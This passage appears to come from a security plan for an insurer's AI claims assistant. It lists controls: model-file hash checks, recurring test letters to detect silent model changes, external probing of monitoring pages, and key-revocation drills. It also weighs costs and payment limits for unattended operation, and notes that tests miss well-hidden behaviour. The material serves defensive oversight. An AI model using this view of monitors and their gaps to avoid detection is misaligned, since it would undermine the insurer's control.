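| 6 | Compare the model's files with their approved hashes | Every time the model loads | 1 | Stops an altered model |
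| 7 | Run the fixed test letters through both models | Weekly, and after every change | 6 | Reveals silent changes and falling quality |
| 8 | Ask the cloud company about firmware and GPU errors, and try to open the monitoring pages from outside | Monthly | 3 | Finds missed updates and exposed monitors |
| 9 | Review suppliers and practise cancelling every key | Every quarter | 4 | Makes each response faster |

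The whole schedule takes about 24 days, or roughly €10,000 at €60 an hour and seven hours a day. The first four steps take six of those days and work even if nobody reads an alert. Model tests come late because they take the most time and miss well-hidden behaviour. A company that relied mainly on a hosted model might move them up, since it can't pin that model itself.

The insurer should review the list whenever the assistant is allowed to do something new. If the assistant later pays claims at night without a human handler, the insurer can no longer switch the gateway off in the evening, and someone who reads the alert at nine the next morning will be too late. The insurer would then need an automatic limit on payments more urgently than another monitor.
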